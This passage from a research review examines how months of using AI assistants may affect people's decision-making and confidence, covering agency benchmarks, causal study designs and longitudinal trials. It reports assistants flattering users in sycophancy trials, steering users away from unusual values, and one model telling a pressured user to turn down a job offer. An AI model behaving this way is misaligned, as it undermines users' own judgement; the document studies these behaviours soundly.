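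They also accept that high ratings could reflect "a robust human desire to defer". Someone who knowingly leaves a decision to an adviser may be acting on her own values, just as many people prefer to let a doctor choose between two treatments. The users who voiced regret show that this doesn't explain every case. But their number is weak evidence of how many others were content, because few users, content or not, return to report how things turned out.

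Researchers would have to ask users later, when they know the consequences. Ruth might give a stern warning letter a thumbs up because it saved her an hour. She might then regret it when the employee resigns, or be glad months later that the assistant talked her into sending it, but her rating that evening would be the same in either case.

### Testing assistants with simulated users

Testing the assistants directly avoids the privacy problem and lets researchers give every model the same questions. In *HUMANAGENCYBENCH*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) define human agency as the capacity to shape one's future willfully by taking action, and they measure six ways an assistant might support it. For each, the table shows what the simulated user does and the average score of the 20 models tested, where 100 is best.

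| Dimension | What the simulated user does | What earns a high score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask Clarifying Questions | Leaves out crucial information | Asking for it | 12.8 |
| Avoid Value Manipulation | Puts an odd value, such as a love of palindromic numbers, ahead of money | Respecting the choice | 41.6 |
| Correct Misinformation | Includes one false claim in a paragraph of facts | Pointing it out | 30.7 |
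| Defer Important Decisions | Asks for a major life decision and promises to act on it | Leaving the decision to the user | 38.7 |
| Encourage Learning | Asks for guidance without the answer | Helping the user work it out | 30.5 |
| Maintain Social Boundaries | Proposes that the assistant become, say, a partner or financial adviser | Declining and explaining its limits | 37.2 |

For each dimension, GPT-4.1 wrote 3,000 candidate messages and scored their quality. The researchers kept the best 2,000, sorted them into clusters and took one from each, which gave 500 varied tests. Each tested model answered each message once. Another model, o3, then graded each answer by deducting points from 10. In Encourage Learning, for example, an answer loses 7 points for giving the complete solution and 4 for asking no guiding questions.

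To check o3's scores, Sturgeon and colleagues asked 468 people to assess 900 of the answers. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Alpha was 0.58 between o3 and the average human score, but only 0.32 between individual people and the average of the other people's scores. The automated scores follow average opinion fairly well, but people disagree a lot about what supports agency. Agreement between o3 and the human average was lowest for Encourage Learning (0.29) and highest for Defer Important Decisions (0.72).

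Anthropic's models had the highest overall scores of any developer's but the lowest for Avoid Value Manipulation, because they tended to steer users away from unusual values. Small changes to a message could also change the scores. One version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet asked clarifying questions far more often than any other model, but asked them less often after almost any addition to the message, such as a word limit.

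All of those models are now out of date, and a single reply can't show how an assistant responds when a user insists. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer models in conversations of up to six turns. Claude Sonnet 5 played the user and GPT-5.6 Luna judged the results. The researchers rewrote criteria from 26 existing and new benchmarks, including HumanAgencyBench, as 809 behaviours that a model should show or avoid.

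| Criteria | Good behaviour shown | Bad behaviour avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted from HumanAgencyBench | 72.7% | 45.8% |
| All on agency and purpose | 56.0% | 43.9% |
| All on learning and skills | 45.9% | 16.3% |
| All 809 | 68.7% | 53.1% |

The tests differ in their questions, length and scoring, so the higher figures for the HumanAgencyBench criteria aren't evidence that models have improved since 2025. Within ImpactBench, though, learning is clearly a weak area. When the simulated user was a teenager, the models were also 27 percentage points less likely to suggest steps users could try on their own.

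One conversation shows how such failures arise. A simulated user was torn between a stable job and a better one far from family. GPT-5.6 Terra began by offering a way to compare the two and asking about money and career prospects. When the user grew impatient and demanded a definite answer, the model replied, "Turn down this offer." When challenged, it admitted it had been too certain and went back to the pros and cons, so someone who read only the last reply would have missed the problem.

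The researchers had told the simulated user to push for such failures. Experts who reviewed 86 of the conversations thought that 61 put significant or extreme pressure on the model. The percentages therefore measure how models respond to insistent users, not how often ordinary users meet these behaviours. Simulated users may also represent real users poorly. Kantharuban and Mueller (2026), in *CUEing User Simulators*, found that existing simulators did not reproduce the success rates and failure patterns of real users with the same AI agent. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using customer-service tasks.

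### A supportive model may not make its users more capable

Even a perfectly realistic test would measure only what the assistant does. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes between a system's behaviour (such as repeatedly agreeing with the user), changes in how people use the system, and what happens to those people. It warns that measures of one can't replace measures of another.

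In the school experiment in Turkey, for example, the tutor chatbot gave hints instead of answers, similar to what Encourage Learning rewards. But students who used it later did no better without AI than those who had never had a chatbot.

People also respond to an assistant's behaviour in ways that a simulated conversation can't capture. If an assistant answers Ruth's questions with questions of its own, she might learn to compare contracts. She might also ignore the questions, demand the answer or switch to a blunter assistant. Or she might come to rely on being asked, as de Jong fears. Direct answers could do her good if she uses the time they save to think about decisions she cares about more.

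Sturgeon and colleagues expect many effects on agency to be too subtle and gradual for this kind of benchmark to capture. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues say the long-term consequences of the behaviours they measured are unknown. The tests are most useful for choosing which behaviours to study in real people, and for checking whether a model's behaviour has changed during a study.

### Connecting conversations to the people who had them

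A better study would follow people who agree to share their conversations, and link these to the same people's questionnaires and unaided tests. *Beyond Feeling Better* (2026) proposes a similar design for emotional support, linking repeated measurements to people's conversations, periods when they don't use the system, and their behaviour offline.

Linking conversations to users would show whether the worrying ones come from many people or a few. It would also let researchers check the classifier's ratings. They could pick some conversations that the classifier flagged and some that it didn't, then ask the users a month later what they did, why, and whether they would do it again. If people regretted the advice equally often in both groups, the classifier would be of little use for predicting regret. The same interviews could show how often people come to regret advice they gave a thumbs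 up, and how many are still happy to have deferred to the assistant.

Researchers could also see whether users who hand over more decisions do worse on later tests taken without the assistant. Such a pattern would not show that handing over decisions caused the lower scores. Ruth may ask for more instructions because she is already losing confidence, or because a difficult month has affected both her requests and her test score. *Beyond Feeling Better* adds that people who drop out of a study may differ from those who stay.

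Some researchers supply the assistant themselves, so they know exactly who had which conversation and can more easily link conversations to survey answers. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) randomly assigned 1,400 American adults to one of three kinds of AI or to none. Those with AI had 12 conversations over three weeks and answered surveys along the way. But participants chose from 16 set topics, so their conversations may differ from those they would start when a problem arises at home.

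Privacy rules generally permit linking participants' data if they agree, but a general agreement to take part may not be enough. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026), a one-year follow-up of an earlier experiment, invited only people who had agreed to further contact. It had ethics board approval and asked each person for separate consent to link their new answers to their old ones. Chat records are more revealing than survey answers, so they need at least as much care.

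In the European Union, people have a legal right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, and both ChatGPT and Claude let users download their conversations. Ruth could therefore give her records to researchers without the provider's help. If the study relies on her consent, she must know what she is agreeing to and be free to withdraw. Health information has stronger protection, and using it usually requires explicit consent or a specific exemption for research.

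Ruth can't consent for the other people in her conversations, such as her mother or the employee who called in sick. Researchers would have to remove details that identify these people or find another legal basis for using the data. They could also have a program rate the conversations on Ruth's own computer and send only the ratings. This would protect everyone better, but the researchers could not check the ratings unless Ruth let them read a small sample of the conversations. She might write differently if she knew that researchers would read some of what she wrote.

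## Which study designs can show that repeated use caused a change?

Suppose researchers give several hundred people a decision-making test in January and an equally hard one in June, both taken without AI. Between the tests, only a randomly chosen half have an AI assistant.

| | January | June | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an assistant | 62 | 64 | +2 |
| Without | 62 | 67 | +5 |

Someone who looked only at the people with an assistant would conclude that it raised their scores by 2 points. But the people without one improved by 5, probably because they had practised on the January test and kept making decisions of their own. The effect of the assistant is the difference between the two changes:

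effect = (64 − 62) − (67 − 62) = −3

The before-and-after comparison therefore gets even the direction of the effect wrong. The users scored 3 points lower than they would have without the assistant, even though they didn't become worse at deciding.

Nobody can observe the effect of using an assistant in a single person, because no one can spend the same six months both with and without it. Rohrer and Murayama (2023), in *These are not the effects you are looking for*, explain why a randomized trial can still estimate the average effect. Random assignment prevents systematic differences between the groups, so each group's average score shows roughly what the other group would have scored under the same condition. The average doesn't show how the effect varies between people, though. An average effect of −3 points could mean that everyone lost 3 points, or that one person in ten lost 30 and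 the rest didn't change.

### What each design can show

*Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) sorts long-term research on people and AI into controlled trials, field studies and simulations. It says that field studies can't support causal claims. That is a little too strict, because some field studies have a good comparison group. The table leaves out simulations and divides studies of real people into more types.

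| Design | What researchers do | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated surveys of different people | Question a new sample each time | Trends in a population | The mix of people may change |
| Cohort | Measure the same people repeatedly | Who changed, and in what order | Heavy users differ from light users, and people drop out |
| Diary or experience sampling | Ask short questions every day, or several times a day | How use and feelings vary together from day to day | Misses slow effects |
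| Randomised trial | Let chance decide who gets the assistant | The average effect of having it | Expensive, so usually short |
| Random encouragement | Invite a random half of people to use it | The effect of use on people who respond to the invitation | Needs a large sample if few respond |
| Staggered workplace rollout | Compare teams that have the tool with teams still waiting | The effect of access during the wait | Managers may choose who goes first |
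| Crossover | Give each person both conditions, in random order | Short-lived effects, with fewer people | People keep what they learned in the first period |

If repeated surveys sample different people each time, users can appear to have changed when they haven't. For example, if 1,000 users average 70 points in January and 500 newcomers who average 61 join them by June, the average score falls to 67 although nobody's ability has changed.

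A cohort study avoids this problem only if people stay in it. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) began with 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and 439 of them returned about a year later. The analysis adjusted for dropout, but any such adjustment relies on assumptions about the people who did not return. Following up with the same people is still worthwhile, because 108 of the 439 had stopped using chatbots and a new survey of current users would have missed them.

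A trial can also turn into a cohort study. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* followed up people after an experiment that had assigned them five weeks of AI use. For the next year they chose how much to use AI, so a link between that use and their problems is no stronger evidence of cause than in any other cohort study.

Diary studies show the order of events more precisely. *How generative AI becomes embedded in design learning* tracked students over 14 teaching days and found only tiny links between AI use on one day and self-efficacy on the next (0.04), and between self-efficacy on one day and AI use on the next (0.06). Diary studies usually let people choose their own AI use, but Neubauer, Koval and colleagues (2025), in *Experiments in Daily Life*, discuss adding random assignment. For example, an app could randomly allow or block a participant's use of the assistant each day. This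 would show the effect of one day's use, but Neubauer and colleagues point out that such effects don't always translate into differences between people. Rohrer and Murayama also warn that frequent questions can change the feelings they are meant to measure.

A staggered rollout would have helped in the colonoscopy study, which compared doctors before and after their clinics introduced AI. If the clinics had introduced it in random order, researchers could have compared each one with those still waiting, and a general rise in workload would have affected both. Comparing clinics with those that already have the tool could be misleading, though. If the tool lowers unaided scores by one point a month, an early clinic and a late one will decline at the same rate once both have it, so comparing their declines will make the tool appear to have no effect.

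### Why crossover fails when people learn

In a crossover study, half of the participants use the assistant for three months and then go without it for three months, while the others do the reverse. Comparing each person with themselves removes many differences between people, but the result can mislead if people keep what they learn in the first period. Suppose that three months with the assistant add 2 points to a person's score, three months without it add 5, and these gains last. People who start with the assistant will have gained 2 points after the first period and 7 after the second, while the others will have gained 5 and then 7. Averaged across two equal groups, scores will be 1.5 points lower after the assistant period than after the period without it, although the true difference in gains is 3 points.

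| | Start | After 3 months | After 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant first | 62 | 64 | 69 |
| Assistant second | 62 | 67 | 69 |

People who had the assistant in the first period score 64 after using it and 69 after the period without it, a difference of −5. Those who had it in the second period score 69 after using it and 67 after the period without it, a difference of +2. The average difference is −1.5, half the true effect.

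Drug researchers deal with this problem by waiting between periods until the first drug has left the body. Waiting doesn't help here, because Ruth will still know how to read a contract afterward. Comparing gains instead of scores gives the right answer in this example, but only because people learn as fast in the second period as in the first. Researchers could also discard the second period, but then they have an ordinary trial. Crossover trials are better suited to effects that disappear overnight, such as how rushed Ruth feels on a day without the assistant.

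### When falling confidence leads to heavier use

In most studies that last for months, researchers can't assign people's use of an AI assistant, so they have to rule out other explanations for a change. *A guide to improve your causal inferences from observational data* lists three conditions for saying that one thing causes another: the two change together, the cause comes first, and no third factor explains the link. Following the same people over time helps show which change came first, but the earlier change may not have caused the later one.

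Suppose Ruth misjudges a big order in February, loses confidence, and starts asking the assistant about everything. Heavier use may lower her confidence further, because she gets less practice at deciding. By June she uses the assistant heavily and has low confidence, but the same would be true of someone who turned to it for the same reason and was unaffected by it. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* describes the same difficulty with isolation, which could be a result of using an assistant, a reason for using it, or both.

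Du and Yu (2026), in *Does low confidence drive reliance on AI, or does reliance erode confidence?*, tried to separate the two directions. They surveyed 387 students of Chinese language and literature up to four times between February and November 2025, asking how much they relied on AI for literary writing and how confident they were in writing without it. Their method, the **random-intercept cross-lagged panel model**, splits each score into three parts:

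confidence = average of all students at that survey + this student's usual distance from the average + deviation at this survey

It splits reliance in the same way. It then uses the deviations at one survey to predict those at the next:

confidence deviation = *a* × last confidence deviation + *b* × last reliance deviation + unexplained part

reliance deviation = *c* × last reliance deviation + *d* × last confidence deviation + unexplained part

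The "random intercept" is the student's usual distance from the average, and the "cross-lagged" effects are *b* and *d*. Du and Yu estimated *d* at −0.28, so when a student's confidence was one standard deviation below its usual level, their reliance at the next survey tended to be 0.28 standard deviations above its usual level. They estimated *b*, the effect of reliance on later confidence, at −0.09, which could have been due to chance (p = 0.072).

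This model has the advantage of comparing students with themselves. A talented student may always be more confident and use less AI, but this stable difference goes into the student's usual levels and doesn't affect *b* or *d*, as long as the influence of talent stays constant. An older version without random intercepts mixes such differences into its estimates.

The weak result for *b* doesn't show that reliance leaves confidence intact. Du and Yu simulated their own study and found that it would detect an effect of this size only 53 per cent of the time. They would have needed about 700 students to reach 80 per cent. In the simulations in *Fitting RI-CLPM Is Not Enough* (Dang and Ma, 2026), some designs had less than an 80 per cent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect even with 10,000 participants, when most of the variation in scores came from stable differences between people. Adding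 a fourth or fifth survey raised that chance considerably.

### What the cross-lagged model cannot fix

The model doesn't control for third factors that change over time. Suppose Ruth's mother falls in March. Ruth immediately starts asking the assistant more questions, while worry and lost sleep lower her confidence over several months. Her high use in April would then predict her low confidence in June, even if the assistant had no effect on it. Rohrer and Murayama give a similar example, in which parties make people talkative at once but happier only gradually.

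The model is also poor at detecting slow effects, which are the main worry about extended use. If AI lowered every student's confidence by the same amount, the model would treat the whole decline as a change in the average at each survey. If steady heavy use kept some students' confidence low throughout the year, the model would treat the effect as part of their usual levels. In Du and Yu's data, the usual levels of reliance and confidence correlated at −0.34, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out zero. Even a precise estimate wouldn't show which caused the other. The cross-lagged effects describe only what tends to follow when students rely on AI more or less than they normally do.

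Researchers can measure factors that change over time, such as workload and family problems, and adjust for them. But adjustment is harder when a factor is both a cause and an effect of use. For example, Ruth's use in January might lower her confidence in February, which might then increase her use in March. Adjusting for her February confidence would remove part of the effect of her January use.

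Rohrer and Murayama recommend looking at **marginal structural models**, which epidemiologists developed for this situation. The researcher gives each person a weight. Someone whose heavy use in March was predictable from low confidence in February counts for less, and someone who used the assistant heavily despite high confidence counts for more. In the weighted data, past confidence no longer predicts use, so the researcher doesn't have to hold it constant. However, the method works only for measured factors, and it becomes unstable if a few unusual people get very large weights. Bailey, Eronen and colleagues (2024) point out more generally that methods for solving one problem of causal inference often make another worse.

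### Reading the results of a trial

Researchers usually analyse repeated scores from a trial with a **mixed model**, which combines effects that apply to everyone with differences between individuals:

score = β₀ + β₁ × group + β₂ × time + β₃ × (group × time) + *u* + *e*

In the example at the start of this section, group is 1 for people with the assistant and 0 for those without, and time is 0 in January and 1 in June.

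- β₀ = 62 is the average January score of people without the assistant.
- β₁ = 0 is the gap between the groups in January. It should be close to zero if chance formed the groups, and it isn't the effect of the assistant.
- β₂ = 5 is the change among people without the assistant.
- β₃ = −3 is the extra change among people with the assistant, which is the effect.
- *u* is how far one person's scores tend to be from their group's average, and *e* is whatever remains.

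If people took the test every month, time ran from 0 to 6, and the change was steady, β₂ would be about 0.83 points a month and β₃ would be −0.5. Researchers can also let the monthly change differ from person to person.

Readers sometimes look at the wrong coefficient. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) analysed data from 992 people who discussed relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. One group's chatbot remembered earlier conversations, another's used answers from a survey, and a third's had no personal information. In the group without personalisation, closeness to the chatbot rose by 0.15 points per session (β₂). The two group-by-time terms were 0.03 and −0.02, neither distinguishable from zero, so personalisation made no detectable difference to the increase. Akbulut and colleagues attribute the increase to repeated exposure. This is plausible, but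 nobody in the trial went without AI, so the evidence is a before-and-after comparison, like the one that gave the misleading +2.

Testing each group separately is also a mistake. If the rise of 5 points is statistically significant and the rise of 2 is not, that doesn't show that the groups differ. The analysis should test whether β₃ is far enough from zero, given its own margin of error.

Mixed models can use data from people who missed some tests, but they assume that the recorded scores are a good enough guide to the missing ones. That assumption is doubtful when one group loses more people than the other. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. About 86 per cent of the two-week group completed the trial's final survey, but only 74 per cent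 of the one-day group did. The two-week group was offered an $80 bonus for abstaining and the one-day group less than $6, which may explain the gap. The trial understates the benefit of giving up AI if the people who left the one-day group were lonelier than those who stayed, and overstates it if they were less lonely.

### Compared with what?

The measured effect of an assistant also depends on what the comparison group does. The learning trials that Contractor and Reyes review compared AI with different alternatives. In one, 572 students at the University of Nottingham studied Esperanto with either ChatGPT or ordinary web browsing. In another, the comparison group reviewed construction engineering from lecture slides alone. An average over such trials doesn't estimate the effect of AI relative to any single alternative.

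A group without AI shows what the assistant adds or takes away, but its members should do the same tasks as the group with AI. In *Efficiency Without Cognitive Change* (2025), for example, both groups did the same puzzles and reading exercises, but only one could use ChatGPT. In the trial reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, people with AI discussed personal topics with it, while the other group only filled in surveys at the start and end. A difference between these groups could come from the AI or from three weeks of thinking about personal problems. Adding a group that wrote about the same topics in a diary would help to separate these two causes.

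If the comparison group uses a search engine, the trial shows whether getting advice in conversation differs from looking things up. It can miss harm that chat and search both cause, such as less practice at remembering facts. Google and Bing show AI-written summaries above many search results, so the search group may be using AI without meaning to.

For personal decisions, the natural alternative to AI is often another person. Ruth might ask her sister whether their mother should move in. A trial could offer people a paid adviser, but an adviser doesn't know the family and has no stake in the decision. Some people find human advice on their own when they lose access to AI. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, about 8 per cent of those who described how their social lives had changed mentioned turning to people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI. Comparing AI use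 with no AI is therefore partly a comparison with more human advice.

Comparing two assistants is the best way to test one feature, such as memory or flattery. But if both assistants lower people's scores by 3 points, the comparison will show no difference. To find out whether months of use affect decisions, the most useful comparison is probably with people who go without AI but can still consult books and friends, with a record of what they used instead.

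### Assigning an assistant does not assign its use

Researchers can randomly assign people to get an assistant, but those people still choose how often to use it. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), researchers asked students to try to use a well-being app at least two days a week for six weeks, and only 43 per cent did so throughout. A comparison between these students and the rest wouldn't be randomised, since they may have been more motivated or more worried from the start. If confidence falls first and reliance rises afterwards, as Du and Yu found, heavy users of an assistant may likewise do worse on a test for reasons unrelated to the assistant.

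The safest analysis compares everyone assigned to one group with everyone assigned to the other, whatever they did. This is known as **intention-to-treat**, and it measures the effect of being offered the assistant. If researchers want the effect of using it, they can calculate

effect of use = difference in average scores / difference in the share of users

In a random encouragement design, researchers estimate the effect of use by dividing the difference in scores between the invited and uninvited groups by the difference in their rates of use. Suppose researchers randomly invite half of the participants to use an assistant. If 70 per cent of the invited group and 30 per cent of the others use one, and the invited group scores 1.2 points lower on average, the estimated effect of use is −1.2 / 0.4, or −3 points.

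The result applies only to people whom the invitation persuaded to use the assistant, not to those who would have used it anyway or those who never would. It is valid only if the invitation discouraged nobody from using the assistant and affected scores only by changing use. The second condition would fail if the invitation made people worry about their skills and so practise more. The formula also treats use as all or nothing, so to compare different amounts of use, researchers would have to randomise the amount, for instance by limiting some people to ten minutes a day and others to an hour.

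### How many people does a six-month trial need?

A short trial may measure little more than curiosity about a new tool. *When Workout Buddies Are Virtual* (2026) gives this as one reason for running a six-month trial of AI exercise companions, which also included three months after the companions had gone. The number of people needed in each group at the end of such a trial is roughly

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

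The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect. If the assistant lowers people's scores by 3 points and the standard deviation is 10, *d* is 0.3 and each group needs 175 people.

Some people will leave before June. Zhao and colleagues lost 20 per cent of their participants in three weeks, Du and Yu lost 23 per cent in nine months, and *Living with AI Companions* lost 63 per cent in about a year. If 35 per cent leave, researchers have to recruit 270 people for each group (175 / 0.65) to finish with 175.

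Others will ignore their assignment. Suppose one in five people in the group without AI uses it anyway, and one in five in the other group never opens the assistant. The share of people using AI then differs between the groups by 60 percentage points instead of 100. The expected difference in scores shrinks from 3 points to 1.8, and *d* falls to 0.18.

| | Needed in June, per group | To recruit, per group |
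|---|---|---|
| Everyone follows the assignment | 175 | 270 |
| One in five in each group does not | 484 | 745 |
| The same, adjusting for January scores | 247 | 380 |

The last row shows how much a January test that predicts June scores can reduce the required sample size. If January and June scores correlate at 0.7, adjusting for the January scores multiplies the required sample size by 1 − 0.7², or 0.51.

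These figures are still optimistic. Zhao and colleagues planned their trial to detect an effect of 0.3, but the effect they found on loneliness was about 0.1. A simple comparison would need 1,568 people per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect that small, although repeated measurements can reduce the number. Recruiting extra people to make up for dropout also does not remove the bias that arises if the people who leave differ between the groups.

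### Why a group without AI is hard to keep

Zhao and colleagues screened 7,900 ChatGPT users, of whom 2,895 were willing to give up AI for $40 a week. At that rate, paying 380 people to avoid AI for 26 weeks would cost nearly $400,000. People who depend on AI for their jobs are unlikely to agree at that price, so a trial would tend to miss the users whose habits are most important to study.

Enforcing the ban is difficult too. The browser extension in the trial by Zhao and colleagues blocked 36 AI services and checked people's ChatGPT accounts for new messages from any device, but it couldn't detect someone using another assistant on their phone. As far as the researchers could tell, 81 per cent of the people in the two-week group who completed the trial fully complied. That share would probably be lower over six months. People who never open a chatbot may also encounter AI in their email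 program, or get advice from a friend who has just asked a chatbot.

Zhao and colleagues point out that experiments with new users will become harder as the number of people who don't use AI shrinks, and recommend taking AI away from existing users instead. But the effects of use may persist after it stops. Suppose two years of use have lowered someone's unaided ability by 5 points, and regaining them takes six months of practice. A two-week break would show almost no change, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the assistant had done no harm.

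Another option is to let everyone keep the assistant but randomly assign each person one task to do alone. Ruth might have to compare contracts herself while the assistant words her letters to staff, and another baker would do the reverse. If people were better in June at the task they had done alone, the assistant would be the likely reason. This design is cheaper and easier to live with than a total ban, but it can't detect effects that spread from one task to the other. If using the assistant for letters also made Ruth give up sooner on contracts, her scores on both would fall, and comparing them would not reveal the effect on contracts.

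## What have studies that followed users over time found?

The experiments that followed people as they asked AI for personal advice lasted between five days and five weeks. Some studies ran for six months or more, but participants chose how much AI to use, so these studies describe changes without showing what caused them. Both kinds mostly measured how people said they felt about the assistant, and rarely what happened to their decisions.

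### Five days of relationship advice

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a five-day trial that began with 1,107 people in three groups. One group used a chatbot personalised from earlier conversations, another used one personalised from a survey, and the third used one that was not personalised. Each day, participants talked to the chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes about a set topic, such as their boundaries with a particular person. About 10 per cent left before the end, at similar rates in the three groups.

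After every conversation, participants rated their agreement with the statement "I would act on the advice that the AI chatbot gave me today" from 1 to 7. Agreement rose by 0.08 points per session (d = 0.08). Ratings of the chatbot's competence and usefulness also rose with each session (d = 0.15 and 0.12 per session). Between the first day and the fifth, agreement rose by about 0.3 points in total, or roughly a fifth of the standard deviation across everyone's ratings.

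The order of the topics may explain this rise, so it doesn't necessarily mean that people came to value the chatbot's advice more. The first topic was abstract, a "blueprint" for a healthy relationship, and a later one was about boundaries with a specific person. Advice about a friend who calls too often is easier to act on than a blueprint, even if the advice is no better. Randomizing the order of topics for each person would have ruled this out.

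The measure that Akbulut and colleagues call "advice uptake" records what people intend to do. They also cite an experiment by Luettgau and others (2025) in which people talked with AI for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships, and later reported that they had followed its advice. According to the paper's title, following the advice did not improve their well-being.

Personalisation did not make people more willing to take advice. On the first day, the two personalised groups scored 0.34 and 0.39 points lower than the group without personalisation. By the fifth day, the survey group's gap had shrunk to about 0.2 points. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may find a chatbot intrusive if it knows about them before they are used to it. This doesn't explain the first-day gap in the other personalised group, whose chatbot had no earlier conversations to draw on yet. A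 simpler explanation, mentioned in a footnote to the paper, is that both personalised chatbots had extra instructions on how to tailor their answers.

The trial ended with a test of overreliance. Participants listed up to 20 uses for a paperclip and were promised 10 cents for each one that was physically possible, plus $2 if they all were. They could open a window with 20 suggestions from an assistant. The researchers counted ten of these as impossible, including slicing bread and extending a wifi signal. People who had used a personalised chatbot copied 0.12 or 0.17 more impossible suggestions on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

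Planting errors in a task like this is harmless, but the researchers counted two real uses of a paperclip as impossible. A straightened steel paperclip can be magnetised and used as a compass needle, and people have picked locks with paperclips. A participant who knew this would therefore have appeared to rely too much on the assistant. People also did the task only once, so it can't show whether their reliance changed over the five days.

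The measure most relevant to this report is self-efficacy. Before and after the trial, participants rated three statements such as "I am able to solve most problems on my own". The words "on my own" make it somewhat clearer that help from AI shouldn't count. After adjusting for starting scores, and compared with the group without personalisation, the group whose chatbot remembered earlier conversations scored 0.05 points lower on a five-point scale, and the survey group scored the same. The margin of error was about 0.08 points, so neither kind of personalisation is likely to have had more than a small effect in five days. Because all three groups used AI, this result doesn't show whether using it changed anyone's self-efficacy.

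### Do people turn from human advisers to AI?

Akbulut and colleagues also asked people how comfortable they would be seeking advice from a friend, an acquaintance, an expert such as a therapist, and a chatbot. After five days, participants were most comfortable asking the chatbot. After adjusting for their earlier answers, friends and experts scored about 0.6 points lower than the chatbot on a seven-point scale, and acquaintances about 1.3 points lower. However, participants rated AI chatbots in general in the first survey and the chatbot they had just used in the last one, so the two chatbot ratings aren't quite comparable.

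The questions about human advisers did not change. Comfort with asking people for advice fell in the group without personalisation and in the group whose chatbot remembered earlier conversations, but held steady in the survey group. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot with a large file of survey answers seems more like a machine, so people are less likely to treat it as a substitute for a friend. But a chatbot that forgets everything overnight hardly seems human either, and comfort fell among its users. The study also had no AI-free group, so five days of thinking about difficult relationships may have made people warier of asking anyone for advice.

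In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) analysed a longer trial by OpenAI and MIT that has a more useful comparison. The analysis covered 981 people who talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to personal topics, non-personal topics or any topic they liked. At the start and end, participants said whether they would choose to talk about personal issues with AI, and whether they would choose to do so with a human. They could say yes to both.

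| Assigned topic | Would choose AI: start | End | Would choose a human: start | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Open | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |

Daily ChatGPT use alone doesn't seem to have changed these preferences, since they hardly moved among people with non-personal topics. Compared with that group, the share who would choose AI rose by about 13 percentage points among people with personal topics, and the share who would choose a human fell by about 9.

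The results call for caution because the groups already differed at the start, when 31.6 per cent of one and 20.2 per cent of another would have chosen AI. If the groups were about equal in size, random assignment would produce differences this large only about once in 300 trials. The researchers enrolled 2,539 people but excluded 61 per cent, mostly for missing daily tasks or surveys. People who disliked discussing personal matters with a chatbot may have been more likely to drop out of the group that had to do so. The analysis adjusts for people's first answers, but those who stayed may also have been more inclined to warm to AI.

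It is also unclear whether the change took a month. In two shorter experiments, Shi and colleagues had people talk about an emotional experience for five minutes with either an AI or a human stranger. Immediately afterwards, 70.1 per cent of those who had talked to the AI would choose AI over a stranger next time, compared with 45.5 per cent of those who had talked to a stranger. Some of the shift in the longer trial may therefore have happened in the first few days, when it was not being measured.

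Fang and others had reported the trial's main results in 2025, in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*. People who used ChatGPT more each day tended to be lonelier, to depend on it more and to socialise less. Those who trusted it more also tended to be more emotionally dependent on it. But people chose how long to talk beyond a minimum of five minutes a day, so the link with loneliness may exist because lonely people talked for longer.

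*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* reports a three-week trial of sycophancy, one feature that might draw people towards AI. The researchers gave people a sycophantic assistant that affirmed their views, a neutral one that took no side, or a challenging one that argued back. The conversations were about questionable choices, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, where uncritical agreement could do harm. About 16 per cent of the people with an assistant did not finish all 12 sessions, and 10 per cent of those without AI missed a survey.

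People still preferred close friends and family to their assistant as a source of advice, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic assistant than with the neutral one (d = 0.19). The difference appeared early and persisted, which is consistent with such preferences shifting quickly. People with the sycophantic assistant were also less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 points compared with 5.70, d = 0.20), although they spent as much time with others. Because these comparisons are between two assistants, they show the effect of sycophancy rather than the effect of using an assistant at all.

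The trial also recorded how sure participants were of their own view after each conversation. Their certainty stayed flat or fell slightly over the three weeks. Those who used the sycophantic assistant were no surer than those who used the neutral one, but they were more inclined to act on the assistant's advice. Participants also reported what they had done on the basis of the advice, though such reports can't show whether the choices were good ones.

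*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika, a companion chatbot, or to play word games without AI, for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. The chatbot made no significant difference to people's social health (their sense of belonging and satisfaction with relationships). However, with about 90 people per group, the trial had an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of about 0.4 standard deviations, so it could have missed effects as small as those of sycophancy, which were half that size. Within the chatbot group, people who saw Replika as more humanlike reported larger effects on their relationships, but this is a correlation, because the researchers did not control how humanlike it seemed.

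Together, these trials give fairly good evidence that a few weeks of personal conversation with an AI can make people more willing to take personal matters to AI. That doesn't necessarily mean they make worse decisions. If Ruth asks a chatbot instead of her sister whether their mother should move in, she may get better information about care homes but worse information about her mother. None of these trials compared the decisions people made with advice from AI to those they made with advice from other people.

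### Do users feel that they are losing autonomy?

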